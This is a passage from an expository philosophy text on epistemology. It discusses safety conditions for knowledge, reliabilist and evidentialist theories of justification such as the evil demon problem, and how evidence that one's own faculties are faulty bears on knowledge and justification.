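Kelp combines these difficulties into a dilemma. If a safety condition is strong enough to imply that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, it also implies that Russell doesn't know the time. If it is weak enough to allow that Russell knows, it allows that Henry does too. Pritchard denies that either of them knows. Mortini reports that Thomas Grundmann defends Russell's knowledge by describing methods narrowly, but a narrow description may also imply that Henry knows.

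Mortini's answer, which also appears in *A new solution to the safety dilemma* (2022), is to make safety relative to an environment as well as a method. A belief is safe, on this proposal, if it is true in most or all close worlds where the person

- forms it by the same method as in the actual world, and
- is in the same environment as in the actual world.

Henry's environment contains fake barns, so in many worlds that share it he is looking at one. Russell's environment could have contained a stopped clock but doesn't, so it would have to change before he could go wrong. Mortini imagines a clock case that matches Henry's, in which Russell comes down to a room full of clocks, nearly all of them stopped, and happens to look at one that works. It is much more natural to deny that he knows the time in that case.

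The distinction captures a real difference between the two stories, but it is unclear what belongs to an environment. If Henry's environment is just the spot where he stands and the view from it, his belief is safe. If it is a larger region, some drivers near its border will be unclear cases. Mortini admits that he has no precise answer, and that we may have to use our judgements about knowledge to decide which environments are suitable.

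Another difficulty is that Russell's enemy is as real as Henry's barn fronts. He is in the house and ready to act, just as the isotope is in Smith's office. If we hold his readiness fixed and let Russell come down a minute later, the clock will be wrong. Mortini can exclude this case only by counting the enemy's intervention as a change of environment rather than something this environment was always liable to produce.

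One could also avoid the dilemma by saying that Henry knows. Many people outside philosophy say this about cases like his, and if they are right, a narrow description of methods gives the right result for both men. But safety was attractive largely because it seemed to explain why Henry doesn't know.

### Safety without closeness

Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, proposes a version of safety that doesn't mention close worlds at all. It considers how the evidence could have come about without the fact. Let T mean that it is 8:22 and D that the clock shows 8:22. There are two kinds of error. Let U mean that something other than the time makes the clock show 8:22, and V that something prevents it from showing 8:22 when it should. Then

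D = (T and not V) or U.

A belief in T based on D is causally safe if T is true in every relevant world where D is true. A world is relevant if each error in it either occurs in the actual world or is likely given the evidence.

- In Russell's case neither error occurs. Clocks rarely show 8:22 for some reason other than the time, so U is unlikely. In every relevant world where his clock shows 8:22, it is 8:22, and his belief is causally safe. So is Smith's.
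- At the station, U actually occurs, because the clock has stopped. A world where the clock shows noon at five past twelve is therefore relevant, and the woman's belief is not causally safe.
- Henry sees a real barn, so no error occurs. But in his district something other than a barn is very likely to look like one, and that makes his belief causally unsafe.

The proposal thus gives the verdicts that Kelp thought no safety condition could give. It also handles two cases that trouble ordinary safety. Sharon's belief that there is a sheep in the field is based on a rock, and Temp's thermometer doesn't respond to the temperature, so in each case an error actually occurs, however remote the worlds where the belief is false. The proposal also doesn't require that what a person knows be probable. If fifty guests promise to come to your party, and each has a 10 per cent chance of not turning up,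 the chance that all of them come is about half of one per cent. Yet if 10 per cent counts as unlikely, your belief that they will all come can be causally safe.

Vandenburgh suggests judging how likely an error is by how often such errors happen in the person's surroundings. Suppose Russell's enemy nearly always sets the clock to 8:22 himself, even when it really is 8:22, and leaves it alone only one time in a hundred. Vandenburgh thinks Russell can still know the time on the day when the enemy leaves it alone, because hardly any of the other clocks nearby are wrong. But if we sample this clock on a hundred such mornings instead, the enemy has set it on ninety-nine of them. The theory has no rule for choosing between these samples, so the generality problem returns as a question about how to count errors. It is also doubtful that Russell knows the time from a clock with that record.

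Mortini and Vandenburgh both depart from the idea that made safety attractive, that a person who knows could not easily have been wrong. On their views Russell could easily have been wrong, but this doesn't stop him from knowing the time, because nothing in his surroundings was actually misleading or because clocks seldom err in that way. A safety theorist who wants to keep that idea has to follow Pritchard and say that Russell doesn't know the time, even though he is looking at a working clock that nobody has touched.

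## Can a belief from a faulty faculty be justified?

Whether or not Russell knows that it is 8:22, he is surely justified in believing it. He would have been just as justified if he had come down a minute later and looked at the clock that his enemy had set to 8:22, although he would then have been wrong. So justification can't require safety or sensitivity as they stand, because no false belief has either property. A safe belief is true in the closest worlds, which include the actual one. A sensitive belief is one the person doesn't hold in the nearest world where it is false, but if a belief is false, that world is the actual one, where the person does hold it.

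Justification might still require something weaker than safety or sensitivity, such as a reliable method. Reliable methods can sometimes lead to error, so a justified belief could still be false on this theory. But the theory may also deny justification to people with faulty faculties. The ranger who hallucinates the sound of his wind chimes doesn't know that the wind is blowing, but it is much less clear that he is unreasonable to believe it.

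### Reliable processes

Goldman's *What is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the best-known theory of this kind. Goldman wanted to say what makes a belief justified without using "good reason", "knows" or any other term that already evaluates beliefs. He first considered the idea that a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Suppose that a certain brain state, B, always produces the belief that one is in state B, and that nothing else produces this belief. A brain surgeon puts a man into state B, and the man suddenly believes that he is in it. He can't be wrong, but Goldman thought his belief plainly unjustified. The case closely resembles Plantinga's brain lesion example.

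Goldman also imagined Humperdink, who studies logic with a fraud. The fraud tells him that any either-or statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink uses this rule to conclude that one such statement is true, without noticing that its seventh part is "I exist". Anyone who believes the statement has to exist, so nobody could believe it falsely, but Humperdink isn't justified in believing it.

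Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes a belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. In outline, his theory is that a belief is justified if it comes about in one of two ways:

- A reliable process produces it without relying on other beliefs, as perception does.
- A process such as reasoning or memory produces it from other justified beliefs, and this process mostly gives true results when it starts from true beliefs.

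The theory fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. A man who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards away is more justified in believing it is a goat than a man who glimpses one far off, and people are wrong more often when they rely on distant glimpses. The theory also allows someone to be justified even if he has forgotten his evidence or cannot show that he is justified.

Goldman at first left vague how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. In a later book he suggested a single minimum, but Alston thinks this is a mistake in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*. We can be justified in a careful conclusion about a colleague's ambitions, or in a memory of early childhood, though such beliefs are wrong far more often than beliefs about what we see in front of us in good light. If someone's vision were no more reliable than most people's memories of early childhood, we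 might well say that his visual beliefs weren't justified.

Goldman's theory may not give the right verdict on his own example, because the process that makes the man believe he is in state B never leads to error. Counting the surgeon's intervention as part of the process would help, since most beliefs that surgeons caused in this way would be false. But Goldman decided, with some hesitation, to count only events inside the nervous system. He also suggested that a process should count only if it can operate on any subject matter. That would exclude the process behind the man's belief, but it would seem to exclude face recognition too.

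### The demon's victim

Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about the world, and asked what he could still know. Lehrer and Cohen (*Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, 1983) used such a demon to argue against Goldman's account of justification. Graham (*The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*) credits the argument to Stewart Cohen and presents it with two characters. Norma walks around a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, in another possible world, has the same experiences and thoughts, but she is floating in a vat, where a computer produces her experiences.

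1. Norma's beliefs about the park are justified.
2. Vicki has the same experiences as Norma, responds to them in the same way, and has no more reason to be suspicious.
3. Two people who respond in the same way to the same experiences, with the same background beliefs, are equally justified. So Vicki's beliefs are justified too.
4. In Vicki's world, the processes that produce these beliefs nearly always lead to error.
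5. So a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is unreliable in the believer's own world.

Lehrer and Cohen supported the third step by pointing out that to call a belief justified is to evaluate how well someone has pursued the truth. If a person has good reason to trust her senses, she doesn't lose her justification because of an improbable fact she has no way of noticing.

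The fourth step requires the deception to be widespread. Goldman measures reliability by all the beliefs a process produces. If Vicki were the only victim in a world of ordinary people, perception would still be reliable there, and her beliefs would count as justified. Lehrer and Cohen therefore imagined a demon or scientist who interferes with everyone's faculties.

Some reliabilists, including Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons, reject the third step. Sanford Goldberg did too, but he has since told Graham that he changed his mind. Those who reject it hold that justification is supposed to lead people to truth and knowledge, and nothing Vicki does can lead her to either. They usually add that Vicki is rational, and that people confuse being rational with being justified. That may be so, but if Vicki lacks only Norma's reliable connection to the facts, it seems simpler to say that the two women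 are equally justified and that only Norma has knowledge.

Internalists conclude that justification depends on how a belief fits the person's evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, defend a view of this kind, on which the quality of someone's evidence determines whether his belief is justified. If Vicki's evidence consists of her experiences and memories, it is exactly as good as Norma's. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz go further, concluding that reliability has nothing to do with justification. But the argument shows at most that a process needn't be reliable where the person is. Trusting one's eyes may still be a good response to visual experience because eyes are reliable somewhere else.

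Internalists who deny that justification depends on reliability have to explain in some other way why experience justifies beliefs and wishful thinking doesn't. They also have trouble with forgotten evidence. Suppose one man learnt a date from a good encyclopedia and another learnt it from a novel, and both have forgotten where. Their memories now feel the same, but many people would say that only the first man's belief is justified.

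Lehrer and Cohen offered a compromise. Someone has "personal" justification for a belief if it is probable given everything she accepts, including what she accepts about her own reliability. She has "verific" justification if the belief would still be probable after all the errors were removed from what she accepts. Vicki's beliefs have personal justification because she accepts that her senses are reliable, but they lack verific justification because she is wrong about that. The distinction describes her situation well. However, like Lehrer's explanation of why Truetemp lacks knowledge, it requires everyone with justified beliefs to have some view about their own reliability, and small children may have none.

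### Reliable in normal conditions

Goldman had considered the reverse case before Lehrer and Cohen's paper appeared, one in which a benevolent demon usually makes what people believe by wishful thinking come true. Wishful thinking is then reliable, but few people would call the beliefs justified. One of Goldman's replies was to judge a process by how reliable it is in our world, whatever world the believer lives in. This also gives the right result for Vicki, since perception is reliable in our world. But he then imagined that our world contained such a demon, who had been lazy until now and was about to start granting wishes.

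In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman moved to what he called normal worlds, the ones that fit our general beliefs about what exists and happens in the actual world. A belief is justified, roughly, if it comes from a process that is reliable in those worlds. Graham lists many objections. He argues that it is unclear which general beliefs count, and whether they belong to everyone who has ever lived or only to present-day philosophers. He also points out that if these beliefs contain a hidden contradiction, no world fits them all.

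The most serious objection to Goldman's normal-worlds account is a case he credits to Cohen. In a distant world, people learn about their surroundings through "clairvoyance waves", which carry information as light does in ours. Their clairvoyant beliefs seem as justified as our visual ones. But clairvoyance isn't reliable in our world or in any world that fits our general beliefs, so the account implies that their beliefs are unjustified. Goldman gave up the account two years after proposing it.

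Sosa tried to keep the reference to our world by letting it shift with the speaker. When we call Vicki's beliefs justified, we mean that they come from abilities that are reliable in our world, which is true. If Vicki calls her own beliefs justified, she means that they come from abilities that are reliable in her world, which is false. Graham objects that Vicki would be right, and that we would be wrong to deny that the clairvoyants' beliefs are justified.

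A better idea is to ask how reliable a faculty is in the conditions normal for it. Bergmann, who explains justification by proper function, does this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory says a belief is justified if it meets Plantinga's conditions for warrant, except the one about the environment, and the person does not take the belief to be defeated. The faculties that produce the belief must work properly and be of a kind that would reliably lead to the truth in the environment that suits them, but the person doesn't have to be in that environment.

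Vicki's beliefs are justified because her faculties work properly, though she is in the wrong environment. The clairvoyants' beliefs are justified too, because their faculties suit clairvoyance waves. Bergmann can also allow that different beliefs are justified for creatures with different designs. For example, Zork's species properly believes that a red ball vanishes when nobody is looking at it, while ours doesn't.

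But the theory works for Vicki only if she has a design. Suppose a brain just like Norma's forms by chance from drifting particles and has Norma's experiences for an afternoon. It is as much Norma's duplicate as Vicki is, and its beliefs seem no less justified. Bergmann has to say, as he does about Swampman, that we call its responses right only because we wrongly assume it has a design.

Graham has a more general worry about all such theories. A Scottish banknote buys a coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't make it worth anything in a New Jersey café that won't take it. Similarly, we need to know why a faculty's reliability in normal conditions should help justify Vicki's beliefs in the vat. Graham thinks an account of functions can explain this.

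The comparison with money may be the wrong one, though. If an archer shoots well and a freak gust carries the arrow away, the shot was still skilful, because such shots hit the target in ordinary weather. If "justified" evaluates how someone forms a belief, and not what the belief is worth to her, we can reasonably measure it by conditions she isn't in. Reliabilists who say that Vicki's beliefs aren't justified will reply that they weren't evaluating her performance.

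### Justified or merely excused?

Williamson denies that Vicki is justified. He thinks we should believe only what we know, and that a belief is justified only if it complies with this norm. Vicki's beliefs about the park are false, so they aren't knowledge and aren't justified. But she has an excellent excuse for holding them. She is like a woman who promises to give a set of keys to her friend's brother and hands them to an impostor who looks exactly like him. The woman hasn't kept her promise, but nobody would blame her.

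Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, discusses the three kinds of norm on which Williamson's argument relies. Applied to belief, they are roughly:

- **Primary:** believe something only if you know it.
- **Secondary:** be the sort of person who generally believes only what she knows.
- **Tertiary:** believe what that sort of person would believe in your situation.

Vicki satisfies the tertiary norm, because a careful person would believe what she believes. Williamson holds that this excuses her but doesn't justify her belief. He argues that some beliefs satisfy the tertiary norm and still seem unjustified. Dykstra replies that these beliefs don't satisfy the norm once we state it carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that satisfying it is a kind of justification. Madison, in *On Justifications and Excuses*, also concludes that the appeal to excuses fails, but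 thinks it was right to connect justification explicitly with norms.

Suppose Vicki shares the vat with Victor, who believes whatever he would like to be true. Neither knows anything about their surroundings, but Vicki plainly forms her beliefs better than he does. Her being blameless can't fully explain this, since Victor may be blameless too, if the computer has made him unable to think any other way. Williamson can distinguish them, because a careful person would believe what Vicki believes and not what Victor does. But other philosophers make the same distinction by calling her beliefs justified and his unjustified.

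If we call only knowledge justified, then a jury that convicts on very convincing forged evidence has an unjustified belief in the defendant's guilt, and so does Smith in Gettier's story when he believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Gettier's argument would then fail, because his cases would not be examples of justified true belief. *Justification knowledge and normality* (Littlejohn, 2020) describes an advantage of Jonathan Sutton's similar view that justified beliefs simply are pieces of knowledge. We seem to be justified in believing what a newspaper reports but not in believing, from the odds alone, that a lottery ticket has lost. On Sutton's view, this difference needs no separate explanation, because whatever stops us from knowing that the ticket has lost also stops us from being justified in believing it.

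### Safety from where the person stands

Whiting (2018), in *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, tries to extend safety to justification without requiring justified beliefs to be true. Ordinary safety concerns worlds close to the actual one. Whiting instead considers worlds close to a person's evidence, among all those the person cannot rule out by reasoning alone. In this sense, it is safe for the person to believe p on certain evidence if and only if p is true in all the close worlds where that evidence is true. Whiting suggests that the person is justified in believing p on that evidence if and only if it is safe in this sense.

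A false belief can meet this condition because the actual world may be far from what someone's evidence suggests. In Whiting's example, Hilary knows that Donald has pressed the nuclear button and concludes that there will be a holocaust. She is wrong, because a computer fault she doesn't know about stops the missiles. But given what she knows about how such things work, worlds where the missiles fail are remote. The man whose neighbour would have poisoned his water if she had lost the lottery is also justified in believing that he is drinking water. A world where he drinks poison is close to the actual one, but nothing he knows makes it close from his point of view.

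Lotteries show how this differs from reliability and probability. Miyuki holds one ticket out of a thousand, and the winner has been drawn. If a 99.9 per cent chance were enough, she would be justified in believing that her ticket lost, and equally justified in believing the same of every other ticket. If she could combine these beliefs, she would be justified in believing that all thousand had lost, which she knows to be false. Whiting avoids this by denying that she is justified even about her own ticket, since it won in some worlds close to her evidence. On this view, she lacks justification even if somebody has secretly rigged the draw against her, which would make her belief safe in the ordinary sense.

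Whiting's account concerns what a person has justification for believing, whether or not she believes it for the right reason. The man who picks 637 at random and decides that it isn't prime may be able to work out that 637 = 7 × 91. If so, he can rule out by reasoning every world where 637 is prime, and he has justification for believing that it isn't. But his belief isn't based on this reasoning, so it isn't justified. To exclude his belief, Whiting needs a further condition on how a person bases a belief on evidence. That brings back questions about how people form beliefs, which the account otherwise avoids.

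Whiting adopts Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows, but his own account doesn't depend on it. On Williamson's view, Vicki has much less evidence than Norma. She doesn't know that there is a tree in front of her, but she presumably knows that there seems to be one. Worlds where there is a tree are close to that evidence, so she can still be justified. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* also concludes that deceived people are often in a position to have justified beliefs, but it defends a different view of evidence. On that view, evidence includes publicly known facts, which Vicki would lack, but isn't limited to what a person knows.

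### Errors that would need explaining

Martin Smith distinguishes justification from high probability differently. *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010) compares the difference to the one between a law that holds "other things being equal" and a mere statistical generalisation. In Smith's example, a computer picks its background colour at random when it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner turns it on, leaves the room, and believes from the odds that the background is blue. Bruce, who knows nothing about the odds, walks in and sees a blue background.

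The owner's belief may be more likely to be true than Bruce's, since people misjudge colours more often than once in a million times. But if the background turned out to be red, Bruce's mistake would need an explanation, such as strange lighting or a hallucination, while the owner's would only mean that the unlikely number had come up. Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if it would be abnormal, in the sense of needing an explanation, for the evidence to be true and the belief false.

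This explains why Miyuki isn't justified in believing that her ticket lost, while someone who reads the result in a newspaper is justified. It also allows false beliefs to be justified, since abnormal things sometimes happen. Vicki is justified because, given how things seem to her, it would take something extraordinary for there to be no park.

Whiting finds Smith's notion of a normal world hard to understand. Smith compares such worlds to scientists' simplified models, but a possible world, unlike a model, leaves nothing out. Both theories also have a problem similar to the one with the ten million marbles. Suppose a historian has excellent evidence for each of the thousand claims in her book. If it would be abnormal for any one of them to be false, it would be abnormal for the book to contain an error. Both theories therefore imply that she is justified in believing that it contains none,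 although she knows that almost every long book contains some.

### Four people, six theories

The table applies these theories to the ranger, to the man whose lesion makes him believe he has a lesion, to Truetemp, and to Henry, who sees a real barn among fakes. It assumes none of them has noticed anything wrong. The verdicts in the last two rows depend on each person's evidence, not on what caused the belief.

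| A belief is justified if | Ranger | Lesion victim | Truetemp | Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it fits the person's evidence | yes | no | no | yes |
| a reliable process produced it | no | yes, unless the process must work on any subject | yes | yes |
| properly working faculties produced it | depends on whether his hearing counts | no | yes, if the surgeon's design counts | yes |
| it is knowledge | no, but excused | no | only if he knows | only if he knows; otherwise excused |
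| it is safe given what the person knows | yes | no | only if he knows | yes |
| its falsity would need explaining | yes | no | no | yes |

The theories give the most similar verdicts about Henry. Only those who identify justification with knowledge have any reason to doubt that he is justified, and even they excuse him. On the other theories, he would still be justified if he had looked at a fake barn and taken it for a real one. So whether he could easily have looked at a fake, which divides philosophers about his knowledge, hardly matters to his justification. It matters on Smith's theory only if we decide what is normal by looking at Henry's district, where a fake wouldn't need much explaining, rather than at barns in general, where it would.

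Even a perfect connection between a belief and the truth isn't enough for justification, just as it isn't enough for knowledge. Goldman had drawn this lesson from the man in state B, and the case of the lesion victim supports it, because the victim believes he has a lesion without having anything to go on. Only the simplest reliabilism counts him as justified. The problem of describing methods also carries over from knowledge to justification. Goldman has to say whether the process is this one habit or everything the lesion does. He faces the same choice with the ranger, who counts as justified if the process is hearing in general and hearing is still mostly accurate.

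The Truetemp case separates theories that begin with reliable faculties from those that begin with evidence. Truetemp has only a number in his head, and from his point of view it could easily be wrong. If he knows that it is 104 degrees, that fact is part of his evidence, so Whiting's condition is met automatically. But then we would have to decide whether he knows before deciding whether he is justified, and his justification couldn't help explain his knowledge.

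The ranger is the hardest case. He seems to hear his chimes and concludes what any sensible person would. Vicki also responds sensibly to misleading experiences. The main difference is that a computer causes hers, while his own failing ears or brain cause his. Bergmann could say that her faculties work properly and his don't, but it would be strange if the ranger were less justified than Vicki only because the source of the trouble is inside his head. If Bergmann instead counts only the faculties that turn experiences into beliefs, the ranger is as justified as she is.

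Counting only those faculties gives the more plausible result, and it suggests that where the fault occurs matters more than whether there is one. The ranger's fault affects what he seems to hear, and he responds properly to that. The lesion affects the response itself, so its victim forms a belief that nothing in his experience or memory supports. Billy's birth defect does too. He sees a ball roll behind a screen as other children do, but concludes that it has ceased to exist. A belief can therefore be justified although a faulty sense lies behind it, as long as the person responds properly to what the sense delivers. A simple reliabilist would have to reject this, since the ranger's hallucinations are a poor guide to the wind however he responds to them.

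The verdict on the ranger also assumes that he has not noticed his hearing fading. If visitors keep asking why he talks about chimes on windless days, he has evidence that the ringing is not a sign of wind, and it is no longer sensible for him to trust it.

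## Evidence that your own faculties are faulty

The ranger's visitors would be right about his hearing, but evidence of a fault can also be misleading. Suppose his hearing is perfect and the visitors keep asking about the chimes as a practical joke. He then has the same reason to distrust the ringing, although the wind is blowing whenever he hears it.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a pilot. In Elga's version, from *Lucky to be rational* (2008), the pilot does tricky calculations in the air and concludes that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while everything seems normal to them. The thin air has not in fact affected her, and her calculations are flawless, but Elga thinks it would still be unreasonable for her to stay confident.

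Elga's pilot really was at risk of hypoxia, so perhaps she could easily have made a mistake. We can separate the evidence from the danger by changing the case so that her cabin is fully pressurised, and ground control warns her of hypoxia only because somebody has confused her plane with another.

1. Her belief that she has enough fuel is sensitive. If there had been too little, the gauges would have read lower and her calculation would have come out differently.
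2. It is also safe, because she is a careful pilot with plenty of oxygen, and in no close world does she get this sum wrong.
3. The warning changes neither of these things. If she ignores it, her belief still rests on the same gauges and the same calculation.

Nozick's adherence condition gives an even stranger result, because a sensible pilot can fail it when a pilot who never listens to anybody would pass. The sensible pilot would give up her belief if she heard such a warning. So if ground control could easily have issued one by mistake, her belief fails the condition even when no warning comes.

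### Ferdinand the bull

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a volunteer in a drug trial. The drug leaves people feeling normal, but it makes 80 per cent of them get simple logic puzzles wrong almost every time. The other 20 per cent are immune. The volunteer drinks a coffee and tries a practice question about what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell him that the drug was in the coffee. He is immune, but Christensen thinks that he should lose much of his confidence in his answer.

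This evidence is unusual because it leaves the volunteer's reasons as strong as they were. If a woman learns that a red light is shining on a wall, the wall's red look becomes a worse guide to its colour for anybody. But the coffee doesn't affect the information in the puzzle, which still guarantees the answer, and a friend who knows about the coffee but hasn't drunk any can remain certain. Christensen concludes that the volunteer must "bracket" his reasons, setting them aside at least in part, because he cannot trust himself to judge them.

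Otherwise he could argue his way out of the difficulty. Suppose immune people always answer correctly and the others answer correctly one time in a hundred.

- If he sets his own reasoning aside, the chance that his answer is right is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.208, or about 21 per cent.
- If he takes it for granted that his answer is right, the chance that he is immune is 0.2 ÷ 0.208, or about 96 per cent.

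So, by trusting his answer, he could convince himself that he was almost certainly immune. A volunteer whose reasoning the drug had ruined would find the same argument just as convincing.

### Knowing what it is unreasonable to believe

Most philosophers who discuss the question say that a person loses her knowledge when she gets evidence that her faculties are faulty. Lasonen-Aarnio (2010) argues in *Unreasonable knowledge* that a person who stubbornly keeps her belief may still have knowledge, although it is unreasonable of her to keep the belief.

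Lasonen-Aarnio's main example is Suzy, who sees that an object is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that a red light is making it look that way, but she keeps her belief. A safety theorist might say that she loses her knowledge because the authority's word makes the trick lighting a close possibility, but if the lighting could easily have been there, she didn't know the colour even before she was told. Another suggestion is that her method has changed from trusting her eyes to trusting them despite evidence against them, which often produces false beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a bad method can still produce a safe belief. For example, a faulty barometer that is accurate only at low pressure gives safe beliefs to someone who never leaves the high mountains.

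One stubborn method, believing whatever you see to be so even when you have evidence against your eyes, never leads to error, because you can see that an object is red only if it is red. But people who adopt this method will also trust their eyes when they only seem to see something, and then the evidence against their eyes is often correct. Lasonen-Aarnio therefore distinguishes a good method from a method that is good to adopt. Reasonable people manage their beliefs in ways that tend to give them knowledge in normal conditions, and Suzy doesn't. She resembles a mountaineer who reaches the top of Annapurna but climbs foolishly, carrying no extra gas and turning back dangerously late.

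On this view, reasonableness is usually a good guide to knowledge, and that is why we deny that Suzy knows. People ordinarily avoid error by forming their beliefs sensibly, whereas Suzy needs favourable circumstances to avoid it.

Another of Lasonen-Aarnio's examples, taken from Williamson, is harder to accept. Fred puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws a ball and puts it back ten thousand times, and every ball he draws is red. The chance of this is 1 in 2^10,000. If Fred still believes there is a black ball in the bag, and could not easily have switched to the opposite belief, he may still know there is one. It is hard to imagine agreeing with him, but that may be because anyone who heard his story would conclude that he had misremembered what he put in.

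Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, also reject the majority view and explain its appeal with Williamson's norm that one should believe only what one knows. A pilot with strong evidence that she doesn't know has strong evidence that she is breaking this norm, so we can criticise her even if she does know.

Closure supports the other side. If Christensen's volunteer still knows the answer to the puzzle, and knows how the drug affects people, he seems able to learn that he is probably immune just by having answered. This is as absurd as learning that a thermometer is reliable by reading it repeatedly. Lasonen-Aarnio could say that the volunteer would know this too, but that it would be unreasonable for him to believe it. But then he would know more and more things that he should not rely on. Christensen imagines a similar case where the conclusion is a drug dose for a critically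 ill patient. It would be wrong to prescribe the dose without having someone check it, which is odd if the prescriber already knows that it is right.

On the other hand, suppose an engineer on the ground discovers the mix-up about the planes after the stubborn pilot has landed. It would be natural for him to say, "She knew all along that she had enough fuel," though he might add that she should have listened. This fits Lasonen-Aarnio's view better than the view that the warning destroyed her knowledge.

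### Repairing reliabilism

It is much less plausible that the stubborn pilot is *justified* in her belief. Yet a simple reliabilist about justification has to say that she is, because her way of calculating is reliable. Goldman saw this difficulty in 1979 and added the condition that, roughly, a belief is defeated if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. The pilot could have believed ground control, which is usually right, so her belief is defeated.

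Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, gives two counterexamples to show that Goldman's condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for defeat. In the first, Harry sees a tree and believes it is there. He can predict perfectly what Peter Unger, a philosopher who defended scepticism in 1975, would have advised. He admires Unger so much that he would suspend judgement if he thought of him, but the thought never occurs to him. Goldman's condition implies that Harry's belief is defeated, but he has no good reason to give it up. In the second, Masha tells Clarence that her department will be hiring. Victor, the department head, then tells him that budget cuts have ended the search, but Clarence hates Victor so much that he cannot believe him. Since no process available to Clarence would have changed his mind, Goldman's condition implies that his belief is not defeated,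 though it surely is.

*Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) instead treats the difficulty as part of the problem of describing methods. Perhaps Suzy's process is now sight in defiance of a warning, which is unreliable. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, doubts that this will work generally. Most people would still call Suzy's process sight, and for the proposal to work, the narrower process would have to be unreliable in every case of defeat.

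Beddor suggests two other repairs. On one, something is a reason for a person to believe p if it would lead a reliable process available to her to produce the belief that p. That reason is defeated if she also has a reason to think that p is false, or that her original reason is no indication that p is true. Unger's advice would give Harry neither kind of reason, so it would not defeat his belief.

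A defeater can itself be defeated, as when ground control calls the pilot back to say that the warning was for another plane. To handle such cases, Beddor borrows a procedure from John Pollock. Every reason counts at level 0. At each later level, a reason counts unless a reason that counted at the previous level defeats it. A reason survives if it counts at every level from some point on.

| Reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
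|---|---|---|---|
| her calculation | counts | doesn't count | counts |
| the warning | counts | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| the correction | counts | counts | counts |

So her calculation justifies her belief again. Goldman's condition gives the wrong result here, because believing the original warning is still a reliable process that would have changed her mind. But the new theory seems to have the same trouble with Clarence. If no process available to him can make use of what Victor says, the theory implies that Victor's word gives him no reason to doubt.

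Beddor's other repair counts a degree of confidence as justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have proved that, on certain ways of scoring accuracy, a plan to update by the standard rule of probability theory scores better than any plan that departs from it. The rule is that when you learn E, your new confidence in a claim should equal your earlier confidence in it on the supposition that E. Suzy ignores part of her evidence, so she does not follow this rule.

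This repair works for Suzy but not for the pilot, for a reason that *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* makes clear. Consider what each of them should have thought beforehand:

- P(the object is red | it looks red) is high, but P(the object is red | it looks red and a red light is shining on it) is much lower.
- P(there is enough fuel | these gauge readings) is high, and P(there is enough fuel | these gauge readings and the pilot is short of oxygen) is just as high.

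The pilot's oxygen supply doesn't affect how far the plane can fly, so if she updates by the rule, she will ignore the warning, which is what Beddor wanted to criticise.

One way round this is for her to treat her own judgement as an instrument. If her confidence that there was enough fuel was p before she calculated, and her judgement is right with probability r whichever answer is correct, then on learning that she has judged that there is enough, her confidence should be

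pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

If p is 0.5 and r is 0.95, she should be 95 per cent confident. If hypoxia reduces r to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, she should go back to 50 per cent. Most philosophers want this result, but the calculation leaves out the gauge readings, which she has also seen. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this approach can't be combined with the usual assumption that the warning makes her rationally unsure what the readings support, and suggests giving up that assumption. Christensen's idea of bracketing is similar, but he describes what she should do without fitting it into the standard rule.

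### When every faculty is in doubt

The pilot can at least respond to the warning by putting on an oxygen mask or asking somebody on the ground to redo the sum. She has reason to distrust her difficult reasoning, but not her ears or the simple thought that she ought to check.

In a case of Plantinga's, a man has reason to doubt every faculty he could use to check whether his faculties are reliable. He believes that he has taken XX, a drug that destroys the reliability of memory, perception and reasoning in 95 per cent of those who take it. The other 5 per cent have a gene that blocks its effect. Later, he seems to get a phone call from his doctor telling him that he has the gene. In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga holds that the man still shouldn't believe that his faculties are reliable.

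Suppose that he does have the gene and the call is real. He sees, hears and remembers as well as ever, so his beliefs about his surroundings can be as safe and sensitive as they were before. But any attempt to confirm that he is immune runs into the same obstacle:

1. To rely on the call, he has to trust his hearing.
2. He could check the list of calls on his telephone, but then he has to trust his eyes.
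3. He could ask his wife whether she heard it ring, but then he has to trust his hearing again, and his ability to recognise her.
4. He could note how well his experiences and memories fit together, as William Talbott, a critic of Plantinga, suggests. But he needs memory to compare one moment with the next, and reasoning to tell whether his beliefs are consistent. Dreams usually seem coherent too.

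Plantinga supports this verdict by asking what we would think of somebody else. If we learn that Sam has taken XX, we should put the chance that his faculties are reliable at about 5 per cent. Learning that his experiences seem coherent to him would raise it only slightly. If everyone who is immune to XX and half of those who are not would find their experiences coherent, the chance rises only to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), which is less than 10 per cent.

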